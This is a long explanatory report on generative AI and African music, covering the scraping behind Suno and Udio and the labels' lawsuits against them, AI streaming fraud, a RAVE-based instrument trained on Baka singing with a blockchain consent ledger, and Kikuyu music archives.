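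Measured by the median, changing the prompting method altered features such as tempo, key and instruments only 24% to 36% as much as changing the model did. Piano, drums and bass guitar took up a larger share of the generated music than of the human music, as did common keys such as C and G major. ACE-Step almost never produced some keys. The generated tracks also differed less from one another in how much their loudness changed than the human tracks did.

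The researchers measured variety as the average distance between the CLAP embeddings of pairs of tracks. It was 0.61 for human music, 0.52 for DiffRhythm, 0.42 for MusicGen and 0.33 for ACE-Step. ACE-Step, the newest of the three models, had the least varied output even though it followed prompts best according to CLAP.

These experiments did not test African music. The prompts came from English captions, and some of the random word combinations may have made too little sense to steer a model away from its defaults. The key-detection software also recognises only major and minor keys, so it would misdescribe music that uses other scales.

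The study is still relevant to the missing-data explanation. If generators produce common patterns even more often than those patterns occur in their training data, a style can be present in the data and still rarely appear in the output. Keating and colleagues could not check this, because they had only general information about the models' training data. But if it is true, adding some soukous to a generator's training data might not be enough to make it produce soukous on request.

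## The keynote warning and what Suno and Udio trained on

Suno and Udio, two of the four generators in the ETH Zurich test, were also the main examples in Goldstuck's keynote, "Generative AI and Music: The State of Play". TechCentral reported that he said "commercial dynamics are really so far ahead of legislation" and expected commercial settlements to shape the industry's future more than legislation would. According to Wits University, he said the industry had gone through disruption, adoption, litigation and licensing in about three and a half years, with little African involvement.

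The question session included a discussion of "creative sovereignty", meaning African control over how African music is used, owned and paid for in AI. Goldstuck said that Africa's contribution to global music "is not represented in all the scraping that has happened". Scraping is the automated copying of material from websites. He saw one benefit in this, which was that Africa had largely escaped the first "ravages" of generative AI because the platforms had concentrated on Anglo-American and Chinese music.

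The two halves of that position conflict. A generator that can't make convincing soukous can't flood the market with it, so being absent from the training data protects Congolese guitarists for a while. But it also leaves them with little to bargain with, because a company may have to pay a label whose songs it copied but owes nothing to musicians whose songs it never used. Goldstuck said that Africa still lacked a say in infrastructure and funding, and he urged musicians to press governments to pay for music technology programmes.

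Besides funding the pilot, Goldstuck is a music executive, and music companies generally gain if AI companies have to pay for recordings. That interest would give him a reason to say that the scrapers took African music, but he said the opposite. He said it in April 2026, two months before the public could search some of the scraped collections by artist.

### What Suno and Udio copied

In a court filing quoted in 404 Media's *AI Music Generator Suno Admits It Was Trained on Essentially All Music*, Suno wrote that its training data included "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" on the open internet, along with text descriptions found the same way. The company said that it had respected paywalls and passwords and that the data included tens of millions of recordings. In October 2026, Suno again admitted taking audio from YouTube with YT-DLP, a free downloading program, according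 to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026), an entry on a site that tracks copyright cases.

404 Media's *Hack Reveals Suno AI Music Generator Scraped YouTube, Deezer, and Genius* describes source code that a hacker stole from Suno. The code lists YouTube Music, the streaming service Deezer, the lyrics site Genius and several stock music libraries as sources. It dates from 2023 and 2024, and one file records 2,013,545 clips from YouTube Music, according to MusicRadar's *Suno scraped millions of songs from YouTube, Deezer and stock music libraries*. The newsletter Product -1 lists nine figures for hours of audio, which add up to 381,813. About 70% of those hours came from YouTube Music, although two of the nine figures are for that service and may overlap.

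If the songs averaged a little under three and a half minutes, as the YouTube Music clips do, the whole list would hold about 6.7 million songs. That is well short of tens of millions, so the list is probably incomplete.

The published figures don't show which countries the music came from. But a company that took every decent file it could find would have collected amapiano unless it deliberately excluded it. If Africa's share of those 381,813 hours were only 0.24%, as in the region-labelled research data, Suno would have had about 900 hours of African music, more than 30 times what the research count found. The "reasonable quality" condition does matter, however, because a filter for sound quality could easily remove field recordings and transfers from worn cassettes while keeping a well-produced gqom track.

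Much less is public about what Udio trained on, and the best evidence is allegations from its opponents. In a second lawsuit, Sony Music accused the company of copying 30,000 tracks, according to Mixmag's *Sony Music sues Udio again*. Nobody appears to have identified a particular African recording in Udio's or Suno's training data.

### South African songs in the scraped datasets

The scraped datasets that developers share are easier to inspect. In June 2026 The Atlantic published an investigation by Alex Reisner of four such collections, together holding more than 21 million tracks, and opened a search tool for them. Music Business Worldwide's *Four music datasets holding millions of tracks are being shared* reports that developers had downloaded each collection several thousand times. Google and Stability AI used tracks from one of the smaller ones, the Free Music Archive. The users of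 most of the others are unknown.

The news site NOWinSA searched for South African musicians, and a firm called Cybersec Clinique compiled a longer list. These are some of the results in NOWinSA's *AI music controversy reaches South Africa*:

| Artist | Known for | Songs found |
|---|---|---|
| Kabza de Small | amapiano | 360 |
| DJ Maphorisa | amapiano | 270 |
| Thomas Chauke | Xitsonga traditional music | 183 |
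| Brenda Fassie | pop | 162 |
| Hugh Masekela | jazz | 137 |
| Selaelo Selota | jazz guitar | 111 |
| Thandiswa Mazwai | Afro-soul | 7 |
| Tyla | pop and amapiano | 0 |

Kabza de Small may have as much music in these collections as the 27.5 hours Mehta and colleagues could identify for all of Africa in the research datasets. His 360 songs would reach that total if they averaged just over four and a half minutes, and amapiano tracks are often longer. NOWinSA found fewer songs by Kendrick Lamar, at 279.

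The totals may be too high, because the same song can appear more than once and one by Kabza and Maphorisa together may count for both. NOWinSA also found Beyoncé in five collections and Lamar in seven, so the tool evidently covers more than the four in the investigation. The Atlantic warns that a song's presence doesn't prove that anyone trained on it, and that its absence doesn't prove that no one did. Tyla has an international career and a Grammy, so it would be surprising if no AI company had trained on her music.

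Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with Goldstuck's remark if he meant it literally. Somebody had scraped a lot of South African music, or at least links to it. It is less clear whether the rest of the continent is as well covered, because all the African artists in these results are South African.

The methods used to build the two largest collections give some reason to expect that they include music from other countries. The non-profit LAION started LAION-DISCO-12M, its collection of 12 million tracks, from artists in different countries' charts and in genre playlists, and ended with 250,516 artists. The collection contains YouTube links and metadata but no audio, and LAION intends it for academic research.

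The other is almost certainly Sleeping-DISCO 9M, whose size matches the nine-million-track collection in the investigation. It went offline in mid-2026, amid the lawsuits and protests described in *Here's Everything Going On in AI and Music Right Now* (Monaheng, 2026). *SLEEPING-DISCO 9M* (Ahmed, Radonjic and Rabby, 2025) describes scraping song pages from Genius, using software that gets past the site's bot protection, and then searching YouTube for matching videos. The result was 8.8 million clips by about 648,000 artists, or 444,450 hours.

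The songs are in 169 languages, including Amharic, Swahili, Yoruba, Zulu and Hausa. The paper groups these with Arabic, Hebrew, Persian and Turkish as "Afro-Middle Eastern", and its text gives no count for any African language. The links are also unreliable. In one of the paper's examples, a search for Ashwin Mentoor's "Messing With My Head" led to a video of Mentoor singing a different song, and the matching software still gave the pair a similarity of 0.78.

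Taking the dataset offline doesn't undo any of this. The dataset is a list of links, so removing it leaves the videos on YouTube, and developers who had already downloaded the list still have it.

### "Suka" and other AI-assisted hits

Rea Gopane made the song "Suka" with AI tools, and CGTN reports that it reached the top of South Africa's streaming charts. Gift Lubele, the entrepreneur who complained of "94 percent Western data", told CGTN that Gopane had no studio equipment, only a phone and AI tools, and made his first million rand within two months. Lubele admires Gopane and has an AI music platform to promote, and CGTN gives no sales figures.

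Lubele said that DJ Maphorisa, like Gopane, had released a song built with AI. OkayAfrica reports that AI-generated songs have reached mainstream South African radio, and that the musician William Lehong is making a comeback with an AI persona called Olga.

These songs would be hard to explain if the generators had learned nothing about South African popular music, but they are weaker evidence than a listening test. Somebody picked each hit, perhaps from hundreds of failures, and that person usually knows the style well. Lubele describes writing the lyrics himself, setting the mood, tempo and structure, and bringing in human performers to finish a track. With that much help, a generator needs to supply only a usable beat. CGTN also doesn't name the tools used to make "Suka", so the song can't be credited to Suno or Udio.

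The word "absence" hardly fits an amapiano star like Maphorisa. He uses AI to make music, and the scraped collections list 270 of his songs.

### Music that nobody uploaded

Goldstuck's claim is more convincing for music that exists mainly in performance. A scraper can copy only what somebody has recorded and put online, and it is more likely to find songs by artists who appear in charts, on lyrics sites or in playlists. Amapiano producers meet all of these conditions, while a group of Kikuyu elders who know a song for a particular ceremony may meet none.

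The dividing line seems to be whether a style has a record industry behind it, more than whether it is popular or traditional. Thomas Chauke sings traditional Xitsonga music, but he has sold records for decades, and the collections list more songs by him than by Brenda Fassie. Much music falls in between, such as old soukous records that fans have uploaded under vague titles.

This changes the balance of harms and benefits that Goldstuck described. Musicians in the best-recorded styles are probably doubly disadvantaged, because companies can imitate their music and nobody has offered them a place in the negotiations. Performers of little-recorded music are closer to his description, but their protection from imitation may be temporary, since any archive that puts their songs online without restrictions also makes the songs available to scrapers.

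### Fair use and the walled garden

The record companies sued Suno and Udio in June 2024, through their American trade association, for copying recordings without permission. The two AI companies have since taken different approaches.

Suno still relies mainly on fair use, a US doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it was copied and the effect on the market for the original. Suno argues that any copying happened in a back-end process the public never sees and served to make a new product. It also accuses the labels of misusing copyright to extend a monopoly over music.

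Suno's weak point is probably its effect on the market. A user can make a background track in seconds instead of licensing one. In a May 2026 lawsuit, the instrumental duo The American Dollar alleged that Suno had cut the duo's licensing revenue by nearly 80%. The duo would still have to prove that Suno caused the drop.

Udio settled with Universal in October 2025 and with Warner in November. Under the Universal deal, it agreed to turn its service into what Universal called a "walled garden", a closed platform where users can make and play songs but not release them elsewhere. Fingerprinting and filtering software would check for copyrighted material. Udio signed licences with Merlin, which represents independent labels, in January 2026 and with Kobalt, a music publisher, in April.

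The contrast is less clear than it sounded in the keynote. Suno also has a licence, because Warner settled with it days after settling with Udio. Udio is still in court with Sony, which filed a second suit after failing to expand the first, according to Law360's *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit Against AI Music Generator*. The table gives the known position in early December 2026.

| Rights holder | Suno | Udio |
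|---|---|---|
| Universal | two lawsuits pending | settled and licensed |
| Warner | settled and licensed | settled and licensed |
| Sony | two lawsuits pending | two lawsuits pending |
| Merlin and Kobalt | no licence reported | licensed |
| GEMA (German rights society) | won its case against Suno | no case reported |
| Koda (Danish rights society) | lawsuit | no case reported |

The Warner agreement required Suno to replace its models with licensed ones and to stop free users from downloading songs. Suno launched v6 in September 2026, and *Suno Is Now (Legally) Training AI on Licensed Music* (Boisvert, 2026) reported that the company was now training on licensed recordings. But *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Universal and Sony argue Suno indirectly trained v6 on unlicensed music.

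PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026) reports that their new lawsuit, filed on 18 September, concerns 60,202 recordings. The original case concerns 560. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 per wilfully infringed work, so the maximum rises from $84 million to about $9 billion. Investors valued Suno at $2.45 billion in November 2025. The labels are unlikely to win anything near the maximum, but the potential damages give Suno a strong reason to settle.

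Suno has asked the court to pause the new case until the judge in the first one rules on fair use, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). The judge does not appear to have ruled by early December. Even if Suno wins on fair use, the dispute might continue, because the labels also accuse it of bypassing YouTube's technical protections, a separate offence under US law.

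Suno has already lost once in Europe. *Humans 1, AI 0* (Green, 2026) reported GEMA's victory at the start of August. The singer Jason Isbell and other musicians have also proposed a class action in Massachusetts, according to Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'*. *Elvis & Eminem v. Suno* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) describes two further suits, one of which also accuses Suno of copying Elvis Presley's voice and likeness.

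These events partly fit Goldstuck's prediction that settlements will shape the industry. The settlements have changed how both products work, but they came out of lawsuits under existing copyright law, and the fair-use ruling could still change the terms of every later deal.

### African rights holders and the licences

No African label or rights society is a named party to any of the licences announced so far. The licences could still cover some African recordings, because Universal and Warner both release African artists and Merlin's members come from many countries. The companies have not published a list of the recordings covered. Suno is also fighting to keep the terms of its Warner settlement from Universal and Sony, so African musicians have little chance of seeing them.

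A licence also wouldn't guarantee that performers get paid. The American Federation of Musicians, a union, has sued Universal and Warner, alleging that they licensed its members' recordings to Suno and Udio without paying or crediting them. African session players without a strong union could find it even harder to bring such a case. Goldstuck pointed out that payments are often based on a rights holder's overall market share, because nobody can yet reliably trace a generated song to its sources. Under that rule, African labels would receive little even if amapiano became one of the most requested styles.

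Rights holders outside the licences could sue, but US law makes that less attractive for them than for Sony. Large fixed damages are normally available only for works registered with the US Copyright Office before the infringement began. An independent producer in Soweto probably doesn't register songs there, as major labels routinely do. Without registration, the producer would have to prove an actual loss or a share of Suno's profits from a few songs among tens of millions.

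The walled garden protects musicians from competing with generated songs on streaming services, but it would also have kept "Suka" off the charts if Gopane had made the song inside it. An artist who can't afford a studio loses more from that restriction than one who can.

### AI uploads and fake streams

AI uploads have kept rising since the showcase. TechCentral reported at the time that Deezer received more than 60,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, the figure for January 2026. That was up from 10,000 a year earlier, and by April the number was close to 75,000, or 44% of new uploads. In October, Deezer's announcement *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) put it at nearly 90,000 a day and more than half of all uploads on the busiest days.

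These tracks account for only 1% to 3% of streams on Deezer, and the company found that up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. Fraudsters typically upload songs and have software play them to collect royalties. If the fraud rate were 85% throughout, genuine listening to AI-generated music would make up 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams.

That may be too low for other services. Wendel (2026) reported in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* that nearly 57% of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other platforms in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. One track in a playlist of thousands isn't much, but it suggests the songs reach real listeners. All these numbers depend on Deezer's own detection software, which it sells to other companies. Deezer has published no breakdown for Africa.

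Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and excludes fraudulent streams from royalty payments. In July 2026 it also began deleting AI tracks that fraudsters had used or that nobody had played for six months, as PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket* reported. A switch that removes AI music from a user's search results is due before the end of the year.

Spotify had removed more than 75 million "spammy" tracks in 12 months, according to the same TechCentral article, and the company does not seem to have published a newer number. The number covers all kinds of spam, including duplicates and very short tracks that people upload to collect royalties, and some of that spam is not AI-generated.

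The fraud also weakens the idea that Africa has been spared. Streaming services generally divide a pool of money according to each rights holder's share of the streams, so undetected fake plays of a generated pop song take money from a Ghanaian singer as well as an American one, whether or not the generator was trained on highlife. OkayAfrica describes a second kind of fraud, in which people use AI to make derivative versions of existing songs, register them and claim the rights, leaving independent artists to prove that their own music is theirs.

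## The Bɛ̀bɛ̀i Engine: an instrument trained on Baka singing

Joshua Kroon says he recorded 37 hours of singing by the Baka, who live in Cameroon, Gabon and Congo. He and Emmanuel Apetsi, an engineer whose other work is mainly on language models, built the Bɛ̀bɛ̀i Engine around that music. The engine responds to a live player with sounds learned from Baka voices. Unlike with Suno or Udio, a musician steers it by playing instead of writing a text prompt.

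### Interlocking voices, water drums and a one-note flute

In *Diyei and Yeli. Yodeling in Two Musical Cultures of Central Africa*, Fürniss (2021) describes Baka women as the specialists in singing and the men as the specialists in rhythm and dance. An experienced soloist begins a phrase, and a choir of women and children answers. Each choir member chooses either a higher line, the "small voice", or a lower one, the "big voice", and can jump to the other at any time. As the singers get more involved, soloist and choir overlap so much that it is hard to hear who is answering whom.

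The songs are short cycles. One called "Raindrops" lasts 12 beats, six for the soloist and six for the choir. Singers vary the cycle each time they repeat it, for example by replacing a note with its neighbour or with one a fourth or fifth away. Fürniss recorded one soloist's part in another song three times and found eight versions of the first half of the phrase and four of the second. Only three pairings appeared in all three takes, even though the recording session called for little variation.

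Yodelling is another way to vary a part. The singer switches quickly between chest voice and head voice, usually with a large leap in pitch, and uses open vowels such as "a" for the low notes and closed ones such as "ee" for the high notes. When two women yodel together, one is mostly high while the other is low. They sometimes meet on the same pitch, one in chest voice and the other in head voice, so even a unison sounds like two distinct sounds. In a ritual called yélī, women yodel in the forest on the night before the men leave to hunt elephants or other big game. The ritual has no words or dancing and is meant to protect the hunters.

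Wits University also lists liquindi, or water-drumming, among the engine's inspirations. Women and girls stand in a river and strike the surface with their hands, trapping air to make a drum-like sound. Devin's *Water Drums* documents how they combine several rhythms at once.

Kroon modelled the engine's conversation with a musician on the "conversational logic" of a flute that plays only one note. The player blows it, sings a note or two in head voice and blows again, so that flute and voice together make a tune. With the flute, one woman performs both sides of the conversation, whereas the engine performs one side and a saxophonist the other. According to Fürniss, the flute seems to have fallen out of use among the Baka.

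### What a score or a prompt leaves out

Fürniss writes the songs in staff notation but warns that the notation can't show their intervals correctly. The Baka use five notes to the octave, and neighbouring notes are between a whole tone and roughly a minor third apart. MIDI, with its default Western scale, wouldn't preserve these intervals either. A score also makes one version of a song look like the definitive one. To find the basic pattern of each song, Fürniss had to ask the singers to leave out their variations, which took a lot of concentration and had no musical interest for them.

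A text prompt is too vague for Baka singing. "Polyphonic yodelling, female choir, Central Africa" is accurate, but it doesn't specify when each voice should enter or change register, and the yélī songs have no lyrics to add to the prompt. A generator trained on few captioned recordings of this music might well produce Alpine yodelling instead. Training directly on Baka recordings removes the need for a score or a prompt.

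### How RAVE turns a saxophone into voices

Kroon uses RAVE, open-source software from IRCAM, a music research institute in Paris. RAVE has an encoder that compresses sound and a decoder that rebuilds it (Caillon and Esling, 2021). MusicGen has a similar pair, but it also has a model between them that predicts tokens, which RAVE does not.

The software starts with 48,000 measurements of the sound wave per second and splits them into 16 frequency bands, each of which needs only 3,000 measurements per second. The encoder then shortens the bands by factors of 4, 4, 4 and 2, or 128 in total, which leaves about 23 codes per second. Each code is a list of 128 numbers, most of which carry almost no information. Keeping 99% of the variation took only 24 numbers per code in a model of string instruments and 16 in a model of speech. The string model can therefore describe a second of sound with about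 560 numbers.

One part of the decoder produces the wave, another controls its loudness, and a third adds filtered noise, which helps reproduce breathy or scratchy sounds.

Training has two stages. In the first, the encoder compresses a real recording, the decoder rebuilds it, and the training program adjusts both networks to reduce this quantity:

$$L = S(x, \hat{x}) + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

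Here x is the original recording and x̂ is the rebuilt one. S measures how much the two differ in the strength of each frequency at each moment, because comparing the raw waves would penalise differences that nobody can hear. D_KL measures how far the distribution of codes is from a standard bell curve, and β sets how heavily that counts. This second term pushes the encoder to discard information that isn't needed to rebuild the recording, which is why so few of the 128 numbers matter.

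In the second stage, the encoder stays fixed. A third network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish real recordings from rebuilt ones, and the decoder learns to produce sound that the discriminator classifies as real. Both stages together took Caillon and Esling about six days on one graphics processor.

A decoder trained only on Baka singing has learned to make only that kind of sound. When a saxophone plays into the encoder, the encoder converts the note into a code developed for voices, and the decoder turns that code into a voice-like sound. Caillon and Esling tried this with strings and speech. The pitch and loudness carried over, and the speech model added formants, the resonances that distinguish one vowel from another. This result is promising for yodelling, which depends on changes of vowel.

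But the codes for unfamiliar sounds were roughly twice as far from the bell curve as those for familiar ones, and the researchers don't guarantee that the decoder can turn such codes into coherent sound. A leap on the saxophone might come out as a yodel or a blurred "ah".

The sound quality is good but not perfect. In a test with 33 listeners, most of them audio professionals, rebuilt string recordings scored 3.0 out of 5 and the originals 4.2. Turning a saxophone into a choir is harder than rebuilding strings with a model trained on strings. The researchers suspect that varied room acoustics in their recordings sometimes made the rebuilt versions recognizable. Baka recordings could cause a similar problem, since the echo from the forest canopy is part of how the yélī sounds.

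RAVE is five years old, but researchers still work with it. *Drum-to-Vocal Percussion Sound Conversion and Its Evaluation Methodology* (2025) used it to turn drum sounds into vocal percussion, and *Feature Encoding in VAE-based Audio Decoders* (2026) studied decoders of the same type.

### Playing it live

RAVE makes sound 20 times faster than real time on an ordinary laptop processor, but the original version couldn't be played live because it worked only on finished recordings. Live sound reaches a computer in short chunks. The network padded the edges of each chunk with zeros, which caused clicks where the chunks met.

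Caillon and Esling (2022), in *Streamable Neural Audio Synthesis With Non-Causal Convolutions*, solved this by saving the end of each chunk and attaching it to the start of the next. The network had also learned to use sound from slightly later in a recording. A live system has to wait for that sound to arrive, which delays the output by 653 milliseconds. A model trained from the beginning to use only past sound has a delay of 52 milliseconds, but its error in rebuilding recordings was about 2% higher for strings, 12% higher for speech and 28% higher for the darbuka, a hand drum.

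At 120 beats a minute, a beat lasts 500 milliseconds, so the slower version would come in more than a beat late. That might be tolerable in call and response, but it would ruin interlocking parts. A saxophonist would almost certainly want the faster version, even if it made the water drums sound worse. Kroon doesn't appear to have published the engine's delay.

He calls the performance a "real-time dialogue", but RAVE alone doesn't quite provide one. RAVE follows the player's notes and changes their timbre, whereas a Baka singer answers with a line of her own. A single saxophone line also doesn't specify what the other voices in a polyphony should sing, so the result could sound like a choir without having independent parts.

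A second model could supply the answers. Caillon and Esling trained one to predict each RAVE code from the previous ones, much as MusicGen predicts tokens, and the combined system still ran five times faster than real time. The engine may contain a similar model, but Kroon's public descriptions mention only RAVE.

RAVE can't compose a song from a text description, because its training involves no text. It also can't identify the singer behind a sound, because every recording adjusts the same set of parameters and the code doesn't include singers' names. Estimating whose voice influenced a particular note would require a separate attribution method.

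### Why 37 hours can be enough

The two main models in the 2021 paper learned from about 30 hours of strings and 44 hours of speech by 110 people. For the live version, the researchers also trained models on eight hours of one person's speech and three hours of darbuka. RAVE only has to learn what a family of sounds is like, because the player supplies the tune and the rhythm, whereas a music generator has to learn melody, harmony, song structure and the meaning of prompts.

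Kroon's 37 hours should therefore be enough for a usable model. Eight hours would probably not have been enough, because girls with shrill voices and old women with deep ones, all singing at once, vary more than one person speaking in one room.

Adding Kroon's recordings to the count of research datasets would more than double Africa's total, from 27.5 hours to 64.5, and raise its share of the region-labelled hours to 0.56%. But they would be counted only if someone described them in a research paper, and Kroon has good reason not to put the audio online, because anyone who downloaded it could train a copy of the instrument in about a week. Other Baka recordings are already available. Fürniss refers readers to hers in a French research archive, and record companies have released albums of Baka music since the 1970s. A few hours of this material, which Kroon's agreement with the Baka doesn't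 cover, might be enough for a crude imitation.

### The charter and who can consent

Kroon has signed a Community Co-Creation Charter with Baka elders. He says it guarantees informed consent, community control over the data and a fair share of the benefits. He told Akademie Schloss Solitude, a German artists' residency centre, that the charter is legally binding. He doesn't appear to have published the text, so outsiders can't check how the benefits would be divided or whether a singer can withdraw.

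It also matters which elders signed. Women lead most Baka singing, and the yélī is their ritual, so a charter that the leading women singers had not signed would lack the consent of the people with the best claim to the music. Baka repertoire and practice vary from place to place, so elders in one area can hardly consent on behalf of singers in another.

Consent has to cover the use as well as the recording. The yélī addresses the ancestors, so a group might be happy for Kroon to record it but object to a saxophonist triggering those voices on a concert stage. Kroon's approach is still much better than taking the music first and waiting for complaints, though he acknowledges that building a dataset with consent takes years.

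### The Songkeeper's Ledger

Kroon thought a signed charter was not enough, because he saw no technical way to make anyone credit the singers once the audio files had left the community. He therefore developed the Songkeeper's Ledger, a blockchain record of who contributed, during an online residency at Akademie Schloss Solitude. The academy's *Call for Web Residencies No. 21 »Polymorphic Futures«* (2025) scheduled the residency for 12 February to 12 March 2026 and offered each of six projects a grant of €1,200. Akademie Schloss Solitude's (2026) programme for an online launch on 26 March lists Kroon among the presenters.

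A blockchain is a list of records, grouped into blocks, that many computers hold in identical copies. Each block includes a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the contents of the previous block. If somebody changes a name in an old block, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the next block, and the other computers' copies expose the change. Kluwer Copyright Blog (2017), reporting on a symposium about blockchain and copyright, found it hard to separate hype from reality.

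*The Songkeeper's Ledger* (Kroon, 2026) describes a dated public entry that names each elder who contributes a voice as a co-creator. Most of the elders have little experience with technology, so Kroon built a simple interface where they can see their names without having to understand cryptography.

Kroon overstated what the ledger can do when telling Akademie Schloss Solitude that it turns a legal promise into "a technical fact". A working blockchain can show that an entry existed on a certain date and hasn't been altered since, but not that the woman named in it understood what a model would do with her voice, or that the person who typed it got the details right. If the entry includes a fingerprint of the audio file, it can prove that another file is an exact copy. But converting the file to MP3 would change the fingerprint, even if the singing sounded the same.

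The ledger doesn't prevent copying either. Anyone can play an audio file, and a company can scrape it, without consulting the ledger. Anyone who obtains the trained RAVE model can copy that too, and the model contains no list of singers. The problem that led Kroon to blockchain therefore remains.

The ledger could still be useful as evidence. If a company used the recordings, the Baka could point to a dated record that the company couldn't have altered. A court might take it seriously, and so might a company worried about its reputation. But the pressure to give credit would then come from the law or from publicity.

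The ledger doesn't handle payments. In January 2026 Kroon wrote that it "could be designed to automatically share" future revenue. By May he was saying that it does not "tokenize or monetize" anything, citing the principle that "some things should be visible, not valuable". Even a version built for payments would need someone to fund it and a rule for dividing the money. Since RAVE can't identify whose voice it used, the simplest rule would be to give each singer an equal share or a share based on hours recorded.

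The record's permanence could also become a problem. If a singer changed her mind, a new entry could record her withdrawal, but the old one would still show her name to the public. Removing her from the instrument would be easier because Kroon could delete her recordings and retrain the model, though any copies others had made would remain.

It is also unclear whether the ledger uses a real blockchain yet. Kroon originally planned an educational website with "a visual simulation" of one. A simulation on a single website gives little protection, because whoever runs the site can change it. In May he said the blockchain needs ongoing maintenance and that he was building a small, decentralised team to do it, so a real one may exist. But if the team's members held all the copies, they could still agree to rewrite the record.

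A signed list of contributors, deposited with several independent archives, would provide much of the same evidence at less expense.

### What the Baka are promised

Kroon says the project will last only if the community benefits, "whether through performances, royalties, or cultural recognition". He has given no amount, percentage or date. Recognition can begin at once and costs almost nothing, but royalties depend on the engine earning money, and there is no public sign that it has.

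In 1992 the musicians Martin Cradick and Su Hart spent three months living with Baka people in Cameroon and recording their music. Proceeds from the albums have gone back to the Baka musicians through a charity. This older arrangement would not have needed a blockchain, since it depended on record sales and on people who kept passing the money on.

### The demonstration and the months since

Kroon and Apetsi gave the first presentation at the April showcase. Music In Africa reported that it included a traditional composition played live on indigenous instruments while the system processed and adapted the sound in real time. This is good evidence that the engine can take live sound as input, but weaker evidence of a musical dialogue, because RAVE would also adapt the sound in real time if it were only following the players.

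The university's stated purpose was "to preserve endangered polyphonic traditions" (press release in Engineering News, *From beats to bytes*, 2026). The 37 hours of recordings preserve performances, but the tradition itself is harder to record because Baka children learn its unwritten rules by joining the choir and imitating the older women. A saxophonist's concerts with an AI choir in Johannesburg don't teach those children to sing, although they might bring in money or attention that helps.

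In May 2026 Kroon's plans included concerts for saxophone and "AI choir" and an extension of the ledger to other endangered traditions. As of early December, no concert after the showcase appears to have been announced, and neither Kroon nor Apetsi seems to have released the engine to the public. Kroon also intends to publish the consent framework as open source so other communities can adapt it. The framework may be more useful than the instrument, since anyone who records traditional music for an AI project has to settle the same questions about permission.

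## TIMah AI and Heritage in Code: two archives of traditional music

Two of the pilot's teams built archives. TIMah AI, by Tora Nyamosi and Lawrence Moruye, collects traditional songs of the Kikuyu, who live mainly in central Kenya. Heritage in Code, by Linda Nyabundi and Gebregziabihier Nigusie, collects the sounds of African instruments. Scrapers have mostly missed this music because it isn't online.

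### Where the recordings are

Some of this music has never been recorded, and the people who know it are dying. LUTSAGA, a Kenyan project that records the music of the Mijikenda peoples, has already lost some of its singers. "When they go, the genre goes with them," project member Polle said in Expression Africa's *Kenya*.

Other recordings exist but are hard to reach. The African Music Archive in Mainz, Germany, has 14,000, but listeners still have to travel there to hear them, according to Africa Is Country's *From colonial storage to open access*. The International Library of African Music (ILAM), which Hugh Tracey founded in South Africa in 1954, has only recently begun to put parts of its collection online. Its recordings go back to 1929, according to Global Voices' *Preserving Africa's musical heritage by combining traditional folk music with modern sounds* (2021). ILAM has also taken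 some music back to the people who made it. This Is Africa shows Cheruiyot arap Kirui, one of the surviving musicians from Tracey's recordings, receiving a copy. According to the same article, Kenya's National Archives hold mostly records of official events, and the national museum's instruments are poorly catalogued.

Digitising old recordings is probably quicker than making new ones, but it can be impossible to ask anyone's permission, because the performers are often dead and their names may not be on the label.

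Newer archives in Nairobi have put much more online. Tamasha Records took over a catalogue of more than 10,000 recordings from the 1950s to the 1980s after the record company PolyGram left East Africa, and has released digitised music on streaming services and YouTube. Suno's list of sources included YouTube Music, so its training data could already include some of these songs. Singing Wells is closer to TIMah AI's goal. Since 2011 its teams have driven around East Africa recording traditional musicians in their own communities. Africa Is a Country calls it the largest open archive of traditional East African music. It has put hundreds of recordings online in 15 years, which suggests that the work is slow.

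### TIMah AI

Nyamosi and Moruye record Kikuyu songs in the field and document the stories and customs that go with them. The recordings go into an online archive, where users can explore the songs, lyrics and background. Wits University says the project prioritizes community consent and cultural ownership, but doesn't describe how the team obtains consent or who gives it.

Music In Africa reports that users can upload recordings themselves, which may make consent harder to manage than that description suggests. A field recordist can ask the singers for consent before recording, but someone who uploads a phone video of a ceremony may never have asked, and the archive would have to find out.

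Accounts also differ on transcription. Doherty wrote that the archive "automatically generated transcription and attribution", presumably meaning credits for the musicians. Music In Africa reported that uploads "are then transcribed", which could mean by software or by a person. Wits's page on the teams describes a platform that "prepares AI tools for transcription", which suggests the tools were still to come.

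The cautious version is the safest to rely on, since nobody has published a sample transcript or an error rate. Still, Doherty could be right that something worked. Free Kikuyu speech recognisers were available before the pilot began, and an engineer with Moruye's experience in speech technology could have connected one to the archive fairly easily, though it is unclear whether it would have worked on singing.

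### Adapting a speech recogniser to Kikuyu

Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser from OpenAI, has an encoder that turns sound into lists of numbers and a decoder that writes the text one token at a time, using both the sound and the words it has already written. OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio, and it supports 99 languages, but not Kikuyu.

Developers add Kikuyu to Whisper by fine-tuning it on Kikuyu recordings with accurate transcripts. The model has already learned to represent vowels, consonants and background noise well from other languages, so fine-tuning it takes far less Kikuyu data than training a new model.

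Akera, Nafula and colleagues (2025), in *How much speech data is necessary for ASR in African languages?*, measured how much less, using Kinyarwanda, a related language. They scored Whisper by word error rate (WER), which compares its output with a human transcript:

$$\mathrm{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

S is the number of words the system replaced with wrong ones, D is the number it left out, I is the number it added, and N is the number of words in the human transcript. Without training on Kinyarwanda, Whisper had a WER of 44.4%. One hour of training raised the WER slightly, but it fell to 12.5% with 50 hours, 9.8% with 200 hours and 7.1% with all 1,400 hours.

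Kikuyu has been harder to transcribe. With 270 hours of training, the same version of Whisper had an average WER of 30.3% and a median of 26.3%. The worst result was 573%, which is possible because a system can add far more words than the speaker said. The Kinyarwanda recordings were unusually clean, which may partly explain the difference.

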